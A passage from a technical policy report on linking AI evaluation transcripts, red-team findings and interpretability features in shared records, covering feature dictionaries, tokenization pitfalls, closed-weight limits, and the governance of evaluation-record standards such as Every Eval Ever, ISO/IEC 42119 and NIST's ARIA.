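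SAELens stores a dictionary as a settings file, `cfg.json`, and a file of weights. Other training code can produce the same two files. dams2005 did this in *OLMo-3-7B-Think Sparse Autoencoders* for SAEs of an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. To use dictionaries in other formats, users write a custom loader, which acts as a converter. SAELens metadata includes the model's name and the location in the model, given in TransformerLens' terms and sometimes also in Hugging Face's. A user can therefore take activations from NNsight and run them through a SAELens dictionary.

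circuit-tracer can use either TransformerLens or NNsight to run a model, and its developers want it to accept transcoders from any training library. Someone who adds a set has to supply a configuration file that specifies where each transcoder reads and writes. They also have to supply example texts in Neuronpedia's format, and may have to write a function that loads the weights.

### When two features are the same

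A feature number identifies a feature only within one dictionary. PyPI lists three sets of transcoders for Gemma-2-2B. The set from Google's GemmaScope project has 16,384 features per layer, as does the smaller of the two cross-layer sets, which has about 426,000 features over the model's 26 layers. Any feature number from one of these two sets is therefore also valid in the other, but refers to an unrelated feature there.

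In an example from Hanna and colleagues, the linked graph probably comes from a different feature dictionary than the one they describe. They asked Gemma-2-2B for the capital of the state containing Dallas and traced how it reached "Austin". They write that they used the larger cross-layer dictionary, which has about 96,000 features per layer, but the graph they link to contains 21 different features, all numbered below 16,384. The link names only the model, so readers can't tell from it which dictionary the graph uses.

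Labels don't settle the question either, because different methods can label the same feature differently. Many labels on Neuronpedia come from a language model that reads examples of when a feature is active, and Lin compares two ways of doing this. For feature 5943 in layer 21 of the GemmaScope set, the older method described a mixture of locations, political words and code, while the newer one gave "cities". The Dallas link puts a feature with the same layer and number in a group called "capital cities / say a capital city", which suggests that the graph used GemmaScope. For another feature, the older method gave "citation numbers" and the newer one gave "say 8", because the next word was always the number 8.

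The newer labeling method uses both the words a feature is active on and the words it makes more likely. Two labels for the same feature can therefore differ because one describes its input and the other its output. Neuronpedia's graph schema has no field for the method that produced a label.

Feature values have a further problem, which is that their scale is partly arbitrary. Suppose a dictionary computes a feature's value with ReLU, the common choice of *f* that replaces negative numbers with zero. If someone doubles the encoder's weights and bias for that feature, its value doubles. If they also halve its decoder weights, the dictionary's output stays exactly the same:

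(2z) × (w_dec / 2) = z × w_dec

A feature value of 6.2 in one dictionary can carry the same information as 12.4 in another if the feature's decoder vector has length 0.5 in the first and 0.25 in the second. Training doesn't always fix the scale. For example, SAELens now multiplies its standard penalty on feature values by the length of the decoder vector, so both versions receive the same penalty. A record can remove this ambiguity by storing each value multiplied by that length, which is 3.1 in both cases.

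Individual neurons avoid some of these problems because they are part of the model and need no dictionary, but researchers turned to SAEs because neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues trace circuits using neurons and report that those in a model's feed-forward layers are as sparse a basis as SAE features. If that holds for more models, a record could identify a unit by the weights, layer and neuron number alone. At least one program for neuron circuits already exports its results to circuit-tracer's viewer. But sparsity doesn't give a neuron a clear meaning, so its label would still depend on the method.

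### A record that links three files

Transluce, UK AISI and Anthropic each cover part of the work of tracing a transcript to an internal cause. Transluce's Docent and UK AISI's Inspect handle the transcripts, and two Transluce researchers, Jacob Steinhardt and Sarah Schwettmann, worked with Arora on the neuron study. Anthropic released its circuit-tracing method for open-weight models, and Neuronpedia hosts the viewer. But Neuronpedia's graph schema has no dedicated field for an evaluation run or a red-team finding, and Inspect has none for a feature, so anyone who wants to link these records has to store the link elsewhere.

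A small separate file would be enough to link results from the different tools. The hypothetical record below connects one Inspect transcript, one garak finding and one feature from a circuit-tracer graph, all from the abusive prompt in section 1. The hashes are shortened.

```json
{
  "link_id": "abuse-0001",
  "model": {
    "id": "google/gemma-2-2b",
    "revision": "4d1c",
    "tokenizer_hash": "91b2"
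  },
  "transcript": {
    "file": "abuse_rerun.eval",
    "sample_id": 1,
    "epoch": 3,
    "reply_hash": "c83e"
  },
  "finding": {
    "file": "garak.hitlog.jsonl",
    "file_hash": "a06f",
    "line": 12
  },
  "traced_input": {
    "reply_characters_included": 24,
    "text_hash": "7d10",
    "token_ids_hash": "e48c",
    "start_marker": true
  },
  "measurement": {
    "file": "abuse-graph.json",
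    "file_hash": "52bd",
    "node_id": "18_4410_13",
    "character_span": [58, 64],
    "dictionary": "mntss/gemma-scope-transcoders",
    "dictionary_revision": "0b7e",
    "value": 6.2
  }
}
```

The tester writes this file after the three tools have finished and doesn't change the tools' files. The `node_id` gives the layer, the feature number and the token position, in that order. A reader's program can open the graph, find the node and compare its value with the one in the record.

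The `traced_input` block is necessary because a graph explains only how the model predicts the next token. If the first insult comes 24 characters into the reply, the tester has to trace the prompt plus those 24 characters. Tracing the prompt alone would explain the first word of the reply, which might be harmless. The block also has to refer to one particular reply, since the model may have worded its insult differently in the garak scan and the Inspect run.

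The record stores a hash of the Inspect reply rather than of the whole log, so a later correction to a score doesn't break the link.

The record should also have fields for the intervention that tests whether the feature caused the abuse. In the Dallas example, Hanna and colleagues reversed and amplified the features for Texas, and raised the features for California to ten times their values on a similar prompt about Oakland. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 30%. A second measurement block could hold the features, their new values, and the probabilities before and after the intervention.

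### How the link breaks

The record depends on the exact tokens, and the Dallas prompt shows how easily these can shift. Gemma's tokenizer normally puts a start marker before the text, and the graph counts it as position 0:

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With marker | start | Fact | : | The | capital | of | the | state | containing | Dallas | is |
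| Without marker | Fact | : | The | capital | of | the | state | containing | Dallas | is | |

The features for Texas are at position 9, on "Dallas". If another tool tokenizes the prompt without the marker, position 9 is the word "is". The error might go unnoticed because one of those features, number 15589 in layer 20, also appears on "is" in the original graph. A program could find a reasonable value there and attach it to the wrong word.

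Adding one to every position would fix this case, but not one where the tokenizer splits words differently. If one tokenizer treats "idiots" as a single token and another splits it into "idiot" and "s", one position becomes two. The record's `character_span` still identifies the word in the text, but the old activation value no longer holds, because activations depend on all the preceding tokens. The same is true when a harness wraps the prompt in a chat template. In both cases, the tester has to measure the feature again on the new tokens.

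Changing the model can break the link in two ways. If the new model's activation vectors have a different length, the dictionary won't run on them, which is easy to notice. For example, Gemma-2-2B's residual stream has 2,304 values per token, so a dictionary for it can't process a vector of 4,096. If the developer has only trained the same model further, the dictionary will still run and return numbers, but its features may no longer mean the same thing.

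Researchers differ on how much it matters in practice if a feature dictionary was trained on a different version of the model. One of circuit-tracer's demonstrations applies transcoders from the basic version of Gemma-2-2B to the instruction-following version. For the newer Gemma 3 models, Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* describes a separately fine-tuned SAE on the instruction-following version for each SAE on the basic one. This requires more training than using the same dictionary for both versions.

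A tester can check for a mismatch by measuring how well the dictionary reconstructs the new model's activations. If the error rises sharply, the old features describe the new model poorly. A small error is weaker evidence that they still fit, since it is an average over thousands of features and the feature in the record may have changed. A model can get new weights under an unchanged name, so without the `revision` field a reader wouldn't know to make the check.

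### Pointers or shared labels

The linking record contains pointers to the tools' own files, on the view that pointers are enough. One practical reason is that a graph can exceed 100 MB, according to Neuronpedia, which stores graphs separately instead of passing them through its website's main program. Copying a graph into every transcript would make already large logs much larger. Pointing to the original file also keeps everything the tool recorded, including fields that a converter might drop.

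But pointers work only while the file exists and the reader has software to open it. The content of a linked web page may also change. When Lin introduced the newer labels, Neuronpedia made them the default for layers 16 to 25 of the GemmaScope transcoders. A tester who linked to one of these features before the change may have seen a different label from the one a reader sees now. The record should therefore include the label the tester relied on, the method that produced it and the date.

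A shared label field would also allow searches that pointers can't. A researcher could look for every model with a feature for insults, then check whether that feature was active in known attacks. The objection is that "feature" covers too many different things. An SAE feature has one meaning and a value of zero or more, but a single neuron can have two meanings in a small Python-code model from OpenAI, where most weights are zero. Lin and colleagues show a neuron whose strongest negative values occur on the function name `sorted` and whose strongest positive values occur on the keyword `for`. OpenMOSS' attention features need still more information because they connect two positions in the text.

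These differences are a good reason not to match features by label or compare their raw values. A shared record can still include a searchable text field, as long as users treat the results as leads. To test whether two features from different dictionaries correspond, a researcher can run both on the same text and compare where they are active. Neuronpedia's feature details can only partly replace this test, because they hold separate example texts for each feature, and the two sets may not overlap.

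For now, pointers with a few required identifiers are the better basis for a standard: the weights' revision, the tokens, the location and the dictionary, if there is one. These are facts about the measurement that a tool can record automatically. The label is an interpretation, so it should be optional, and a record should be able to hold more than one.

### What closed weights rule out

An outside tester who can use a commercial model only through a hosted service can't read its activations, train a dictionary on them or change a feature to see what happens. The tester would therefore have nothing to put in the measurement block, however good the format. They could trace an open model that fails on the same prompt, but the result would be only a hypothesis about the commercial model.

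The developer of a model with closed weights can still publish interpretability results. Neuronpedia, for example, displays Anthropic's graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku in the same viewer as graphs of open models. Outsiders can examine the features and links in Anthropic's graphs, but they can't generate a graph for a new prompt or find out whether the published examples are typical.

Intervention results are the most useful results such a developer could report, because a reader can understand them without the weights. Suppose a developer finds features that seem to cause the abuse. It could report that the model produced abuse in 24 of 200 runs normally, in 3 of 200 with those features suppressed, and in 23 of 200 with the same number of unrelated features suppressed. It would also need to report how suppression affected ordinary tasks, because abuse would also fall if the model could no longer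 write coherent text. These results are failure rates, so they would fit in an Every Eval Ever record, with the intervention described in `additional_details`.

A developer that considers the feature numbers and layers trade secrets can withhold them and give each set of weights and each dictionary a fixed code name, so that readers could tell whether two reports concern the same version. Readers would still have to trust the measurements, but an auditor could reduce the risk of selective reporting by choosing the prompts after the developer has committed to a dictionary and a list of features.

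NDIF, a research service, runs NNsight experiments on its own machines so that people can study models too large for their own computers. A developer could offer a similar service for a closed model, where an approved tester submits an experiment and receives only agreed measurements. The tester could then fill in the linking record, using code names where the public model and dictionary names would normally go. Other readers could verify the transcript and the finding, but only someone with the same access could repeat the measurement.

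## Who should own and maintain a standard

A record that links a transcript, a red-team finding and a feature is useful only while someone maintains the formats it points to. That person has to decide which fields to add, when to rename one and how to handle errors. Research communities such as the EvalEval Coalition can agree on a format in the open. A single institution or company, such as UK AISI or Nvidia, can define the format of a tool it already maintains. Formal standards bodies, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), can publish a document after their committees approve it. Each type of steward has different strengths:

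| | Research community | Single institution or company | Formal standards body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | months, depending on volunteers | as fast as its next release | often years |
| Neutrality | good while several employers share the work | low | good in its rules, but industry staff hold many seats |
| Technical detail | schema, validator and converters | format and the code that writes it | mostly methods of testing so far |
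| Power to secure adoption | persuasion and academic credit | reaches every user of the tool | contracts and law |

### How Every Eval Ever makes decisions

Every Eval Ever has contributors, community reviewers and core maintainers. Contributors submit records, converters and proposals. Reviewers are volunteer experts who assess proposals in their own fields. Maintainers release new versions of the schema and have the final say on contested proposals. Contributors can become maintainers after several contributions if the community accepts them.

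Maintainers handle routine changes as they arrive, including new optional fields that break nothing. A larger change, such as a new interaction type, starts with a public proposal that explains the problem and the alternatives. After open discussion, the maintainers accept, amend, postpone or decline it. If they can't reach consensus, the majority decides, and the schema's changelog records the objections.

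Those recorded objections could help users later. Suppose the maintainers added a field for the number of attempts in a red-team test, and two of them objected because tools count attempts differently. A user who found inconsistent counts could learn from the changelog what caused them and that the maintainers knew about the problem.

The governance rules that Batzner and colleagues describe have no deadline for discussion, no outside appeal and no limit on how many maintainers can work for the same employer. The backlog of comments on version 0.2.2 suggests that an open process can also be slow.

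### Corrections that keep the old record

Nobody may change an accepted record, because a published analysis may depend on it. To correct one, a contributor submits a new record with its own identifier. The new record links to the old one in a `preceded_by` field, and the old record links back in a `superseded_by` field. A retracted record stays in the database with a flag and a reason for the retraction.

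For example, a contributor could use this method to correct the record from section 2 that names Ollama as the developer of a Qwen model. The database would then hold two records of one run. An analyst's program would have to follow the pointers to avoid counting the run twice.

Batzner and colleagues call these rules a proposal, since no one had yet disputed a record. The rules slightly contradict each other, because adding `superseded_by` to the old record changes a file that is supposed to stay unchanged. Anyone who downloaded the file earlier would also miss the correction. A separate public list of corrections would solve both problems.

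The rules also don't provide for deletion. That is reasonable for a wrong score, but not for an instance-level file that contains a customer's password or a working attack prompt, so the maintainers will probably need an exception.

People sometimes agree on the facts of a run but not on whether it was fair. Batzner and colleagues imagine an agent's developers complaining that a leaderboard used an outdated harness. The maintainers would keep the record, mark it as disputed, link to the discussion and invite the developers to submit a new run, without ruling on which result is correct. This protects the project's neutrality, which is a concern because some of its leaders work for companies that develop models, but users have to settle the dispute themselves.

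### What made Croissant spread

Every Eval Ever's governance follows that of Croissant, the dataset format maintained by the industry consortium MLCommons. Batzner and colleagues credit Croissant and similar standards with improving reproducibility but don't examine why people adopted them.

Two developments probably helped Croissant spread. Large dataset hosts, including Hugging Face and Kaggle, began to generate Croissant files automatically, so many dataset authors got one without any work. NeurIPS later required Croissant files with papers submitted to its datasets track. The two effects are hard to separate, but the requirement was easier to accept because the hosts were already generating the files for many authors.

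Every Eval Ever currently relies more on crediting contributors. Substantial contributors to a release can become co-authors of its paper, and the first paper grew out of a shared task that offered co-authorship on these terms. Co-authorship gives people a stronger reason to submit many records before a deadline than to maintain a converter for years afterwards.

Descriptions would be harder to generate automatically for evaluations than for datasets. Hugging Face can describe a dataset by inspecting files on its own servers, but it can't find out the temperature or prompt of an evaluation that ran elsewhere. The closest equivalent would be an export command in each harness, since the harness has that information, but its maintainers would have to agree. A conference could avoid needing their consent by asking authors to run the existing converters on their logs and submit the results with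 their papers.

IBM Research quotes Batzner as expecting reporting practices to shift "once the community sets a new standard". Croissant's history suggests that such a shift also requires hosts and conferences to make the standard easy or compulsory to use.

### OpenAI's purchase of promptfoo

A company or institution that controls both a tool and its format can change them together, as UK AISI did with Inspect's logs. But the format then depends on the owner's interests, and ownership can change.

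On 9 March 2026, OpenAI announced that it would buy Promptfoo and build its security tests into Frontier, OpenAI's platform for companies that run AI agents. Promptfoo wrote in a notice dated 16 March that it "has joined OpenAI", which implies the deal had closed.

OpenAI promised to keep building Promptfoo's open-source project. In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, the founders, Webster and D'Angelo, promised that the tool would continue to support many providers and models, and reported that 130,000 developers used it each month. The code remains under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and redistribute it.

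The concern is that OpenAI now owns a tool that people use to test both its models and its competitors'. The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies* calls the promise to keep the project open source "the line to watch". But OpenAI could keep the code open and still favour its own products, for example by offering new attacks in Frontier first or neglecting the export formats that rival products read. OpenAI is not reported to have done either.

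The licence offers some protection because volunteers could continue developing the last open version. But they would start without promptfoo's staff, who numbered 23 at the time of the sale. The licence also doesn't require future versions to keep the same output fields. If OpenAI changed the meaning of `success`, DefectDojo's converter would need an update even if the code stayed open.

### Nvidia's planned purchase of Hugging Face

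Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face matters more for shared records because Hugging Face hosts Every Eval Ever's database. Nvidia confirmed the $12.93 billion deal on 3 September 2026. TechRadar's *'The planets aligned'* reports that about $11.9 billion is for the company and about $1 billion is for keeping its staff.

The deal still needs regulatory approval. The US Department of Justice has asked whether the deal would let Nvidia capture an important distribution point for AI, according to *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, a report carried by NDTV. The report adds that such inquiries aren't evidence of wrongdoing. In mid-November, Mint's *What would Jensen Huang's Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?* still forecast that the deal would close in the first half of 2027.

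Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has promised that Hugging Face will support models from every developer and work with different chips and cloud services. "Nvidia compute will not be required," he wrote (quoted in *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion*, The Indian Express, 2026). The newspaper also reports the concern that Nvidia could still make models on the site run fastest on its own chips.

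Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called concentration of power "the biggest risk in AI". Lilly (2026) reports in *It's Official* that he turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia in 2025.

Huang resigned in mid-November 2026, which raised doubts about whether Nvidia would keep supporting open models. In response, Delangue promised to continue Hugging Face's open-source work. Huang returned after eleven days, according to *NVIDIA-Aktie und die Rückkehr von Jensen Huang* (dpa-AFX, 2026). The episode shows that a promise is weak when it depends on one executive, whereas a licence or a written charter would have stayed in force whoever ran the company.

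Huang's promises concern models, chips and cloud services, not evaluation records. The purchase could affect Every Eval Ever in several ways:

| Part of the project | Present arrangement | What Nvidia would gain |
|---|---|---|
| Schema | public discussion on GitHub and Slack | influence through Hugging Face's staff |
| Database | files on Hugging Face | control of the servers and access rules |
| Submissions | pull requests and a validation bot on Hugging Face | control of the service they depend on |
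| Display of scores | model pages and leaderboards on the Hub | control of pages where its own models compete |

Nvidia would not gain control of the Every Eval Ever schema itself. Only two of the paper's 48 authors list Hugging Face as their employer, though one of them, Avijit Ghosh, oversees the project. This report judges a format's neutrality by who controls it, regardless of who owns the servers. The schema is already discussed on GitHub, which belongs to Microsoft, the maintainer of PyRIT.

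Company influence could become a problem if Every Eval Ever added fields for red-team findings. Nvidia maintains garak, so it would have an interest in whether those fields suited garak's probes and detectors. Limiting how many maintainers can come from one employer would reduce this risk, as would requiring maintainers to declare their interests before a vote.

The database is easier to protect. Its records are ordinary files with identifiers that don't depend on Hugging Face, so a university could keep a complete copy. If the project had to move, its maintainers would need to rebuild the submission process and replace links to the Hub, but they would not lose the data.

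### What formal standards bodies have produced

Formal bodies have worked mostly on standards for testing and reporting, which cover what people should do and write down, rather than on data formats, which specify where a program can find each value. For example, a reporting standard might call for evaluators to state their uncertainty. Every Eval Ever's schema is more precise and puts a standard error under `score_details.uncertainty.standard_error`.

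ISO and its sister organisation IEC have a joint committee on AI, called JTC 1/SC 42. Its main work on testing is the 42119 series:

| Part | Subject | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | overview of AI testing | published in November 2025 |
| 3 | verification and validation | second final draft, February 2026 |
| 7 | red teaming | under development |
| 8 | generative systems that turn text prompts into text | working-group draft |

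Part 2 of ISO/IEC 42119 applies an existing series of software-testing standards to AI and uses a system's risks to choose tests (ISO, 2025). Part 3 covers formal methods, simulation and evaluation (ISO, 2026). SGS's *Announcing the ISO/IEC 42119 Series* (2026) says Part 7 will set out structured adversarial testing. According to ISO, Part 8 will build on Part 7 and include advice on interpreting and documenting results.

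None of these descriptions mentions a machine-readable format. A reseller's summary of ISO's Part 2 mentions "standardized test records", but this could mean documents with fixed headings rather than files with fixed fields.

The series could still help to connect tools. The red-teaming tools in section 6 differ in what they count as an attempt or a success. If Part 7 defines these terms, a schema could adopt its definitions, and fields that two tools now fill in differently would have the same meaning in both. The committee would not have to design a file format.

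CEN, CENELEC and ETSI write European standards, sometimes at the European Commission's request. CEN and CENELEC have been drafting standards to support the EU AI Act, including one on quality management. ETSI has published basic cybersecurity requirements for AI systems. These documents set requirements for organisations and products rather than defining the fields of an evaluation record.

O'Keefe, Leung and Anderljung, writing while the AI Act was still a proposal, make a case for formal bodies. These usually have rules for open participation, a balance of interests and appeals. US antitrust law also gives genuine standard-setting some special protection, which could partly answer the concern in section 4 that rivals might break competition law by exchanging results.

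O'Keefe and colleagues also list drawbacks of formal bodies. They are slow, and industry employees are heavily represented in them. Their standards often cost hundreds of dollars, which discourages volunteers. ISO charges 159 Swiss francs for Part 2, while Every Eval Ever's schema is free.

A community can also develop a format first and seek formal approval later. A commenter on the essay by O'Keefe and colleagues suggests the Joint Development Foundation, which provides a legal home for open specifications. SPDX, a format for listing software components, took this route and became an ISO standard in 2021 after years of use. Every Eval Ever would need a more settled schema first, because formal approval slows later changes.

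### NIST's ARIA program

NIST, the US government's standards agency, has worked on both testing and reporting. Its ARIA program tests AI applications through one simple interface. Testing software opens a session with a key, sends text, receives a response and closes the session. The application stays on its developer's servers, so the developer doesn't have to hand over the model.

NIST uses this interface for ordinary model tests, red teaming and field tests with users. The users fill in questionnaires, and annotators judge the logs. The interface standardizes how a tester reaches the application, which would help anyone who wanted to run the same attack on several products. It doesn't by itself give other tools a standard results file.

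NIST also planned a measure called CoRIx, in which the score is a tree rather than one number. The individual answers are at the bottom, and each level above summarizes the one below. In a worked example, users' answers from a field test give 0.375 and annotators' answers give 0.533, for an average of 0.454. Red teaming gives 0.838. The score for fairness and bias is the higher of 0.454 and 0.838.

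If NIST had averaged the field test and red teaming scores instead, the result would have been 0.646. A shared record therefore needs to include the rule for calculating each summary score as well as the numbers. Every Eval Ever lists results separately, so it would be hard to store a tree of summary scores in it.

Keeping the individual answers also helps readers find mistakes. In NIST's field-test example, two annotators give scores of 4 and 3 on one question, but the average is listed as 4.5 out of 5. No weighted average of 4 and 3 can be that high. The example is only illustrative, but a reader who saw only the final score of 0.838 could not notice the problem.

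### The Canadian principles on what to share

The Canadian AI Safety Institute's principles appear in a post from the federal industry department, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*. The post belongs to a series by an international network of government bodies that test advanced AI. It recommends transparency by default and lists what an evaluator should report. Every Eval Ever has fields for some of these items:

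| What evaluators should report | Where it could go in Every Eval Ever |
|---|---|
| Purpose and context of use | `additional_details` |
| Metric and method | `metric_config`, with other details elsewhere |
| Model and settings | `model_info`, `generation_config` |
| Uncertainty | `score_details` |
| Conflicts of interest | partly in `evaluator_relationship` |
| Reasons for withholding information | `additional_details` |

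The Canadian principles and the Every Eval Ever schema are complementary, and an evaluator should use both. A report that follows the principles could still be a PDF that no program can read, and a valid Every Eval Ever record could leave out the purpose of the test and any conflict of interest beyond the evaluator's basic relationship to the developer.

Reporting uncertainty matters when comparing models' scores. A model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% confidence interval of about 74% to 89%, so another model's score of 87 is weak evidence that it is better. A schema can provide a field for the interval, but only a reporting rule can make evaluators fill it in.

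ISED recommends withholding hazardous test data, attack methods that could help criminals, and part of each test set to prevent contamination. It distinguishes between the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developer, who may need full details to fix a problem. This distinction supports the tiered records proposed in section 4. The network's members could try this format among themselves first, since ISED already considers them suitable to receive sensitive results.

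ISED also warns that rigid standards can encourage gaming or limit innovation. It expects evaluators to use report templates more often and points to one from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST. It cites NIST's 800-2 guidance for more detail on automated evaluations. A flexible template suits human readers, but a converter needs predictable fields, so one solution is to fix the format of common items, such as the model version and score, and leave the explanation as free text.

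### Whether the law creates demand

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them using standardised protocols and tools, and to document adversarial testing. It also allows the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and to request access to the models through an API or to their source code. None of these provisions prescribes a file format for results, but the Commission can make later rules on how it conducts its evaluations, and those could specify a format.

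Batzner and colleagues argue that the Act requires reproducible risk assessments, and that current reporting is not standardized enough for them to be reproduced. This is a good reason to keep better records, but developers could meet a legal documentation requirement with long reports and spreadsheets.

Illinois and California may add to the demand for a standard. Illinois SB 315 provides for audits from 2028, and California's auditor registry could make qualified auditors easier to identify. It is unclear whether either measure prescribes a data format, and the registry may not affect how auditors exchange evidence.

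Demand for a common format will probably grow when one auditor examines several developers, or one developer has to send similar evidence to several authorities. A single export would save work in both cases. Access to complete evidence would still need separate legal or contractual rules, as METR's inquiry at OpenAI showed.

Lawmakers would also have to avoid fixing a format too early. O'Keefe and colleagues note that standards bodies can usually update a standard faster than governments can change regulation. A law could specify what evidence auditors must receive and let a regulator name the accepted formats and versions in guidance. If a law had instead required OpenTelemetry's `gen_ai.system` field, developers would still have to supply it even though OpenTelemetry has replaced it.
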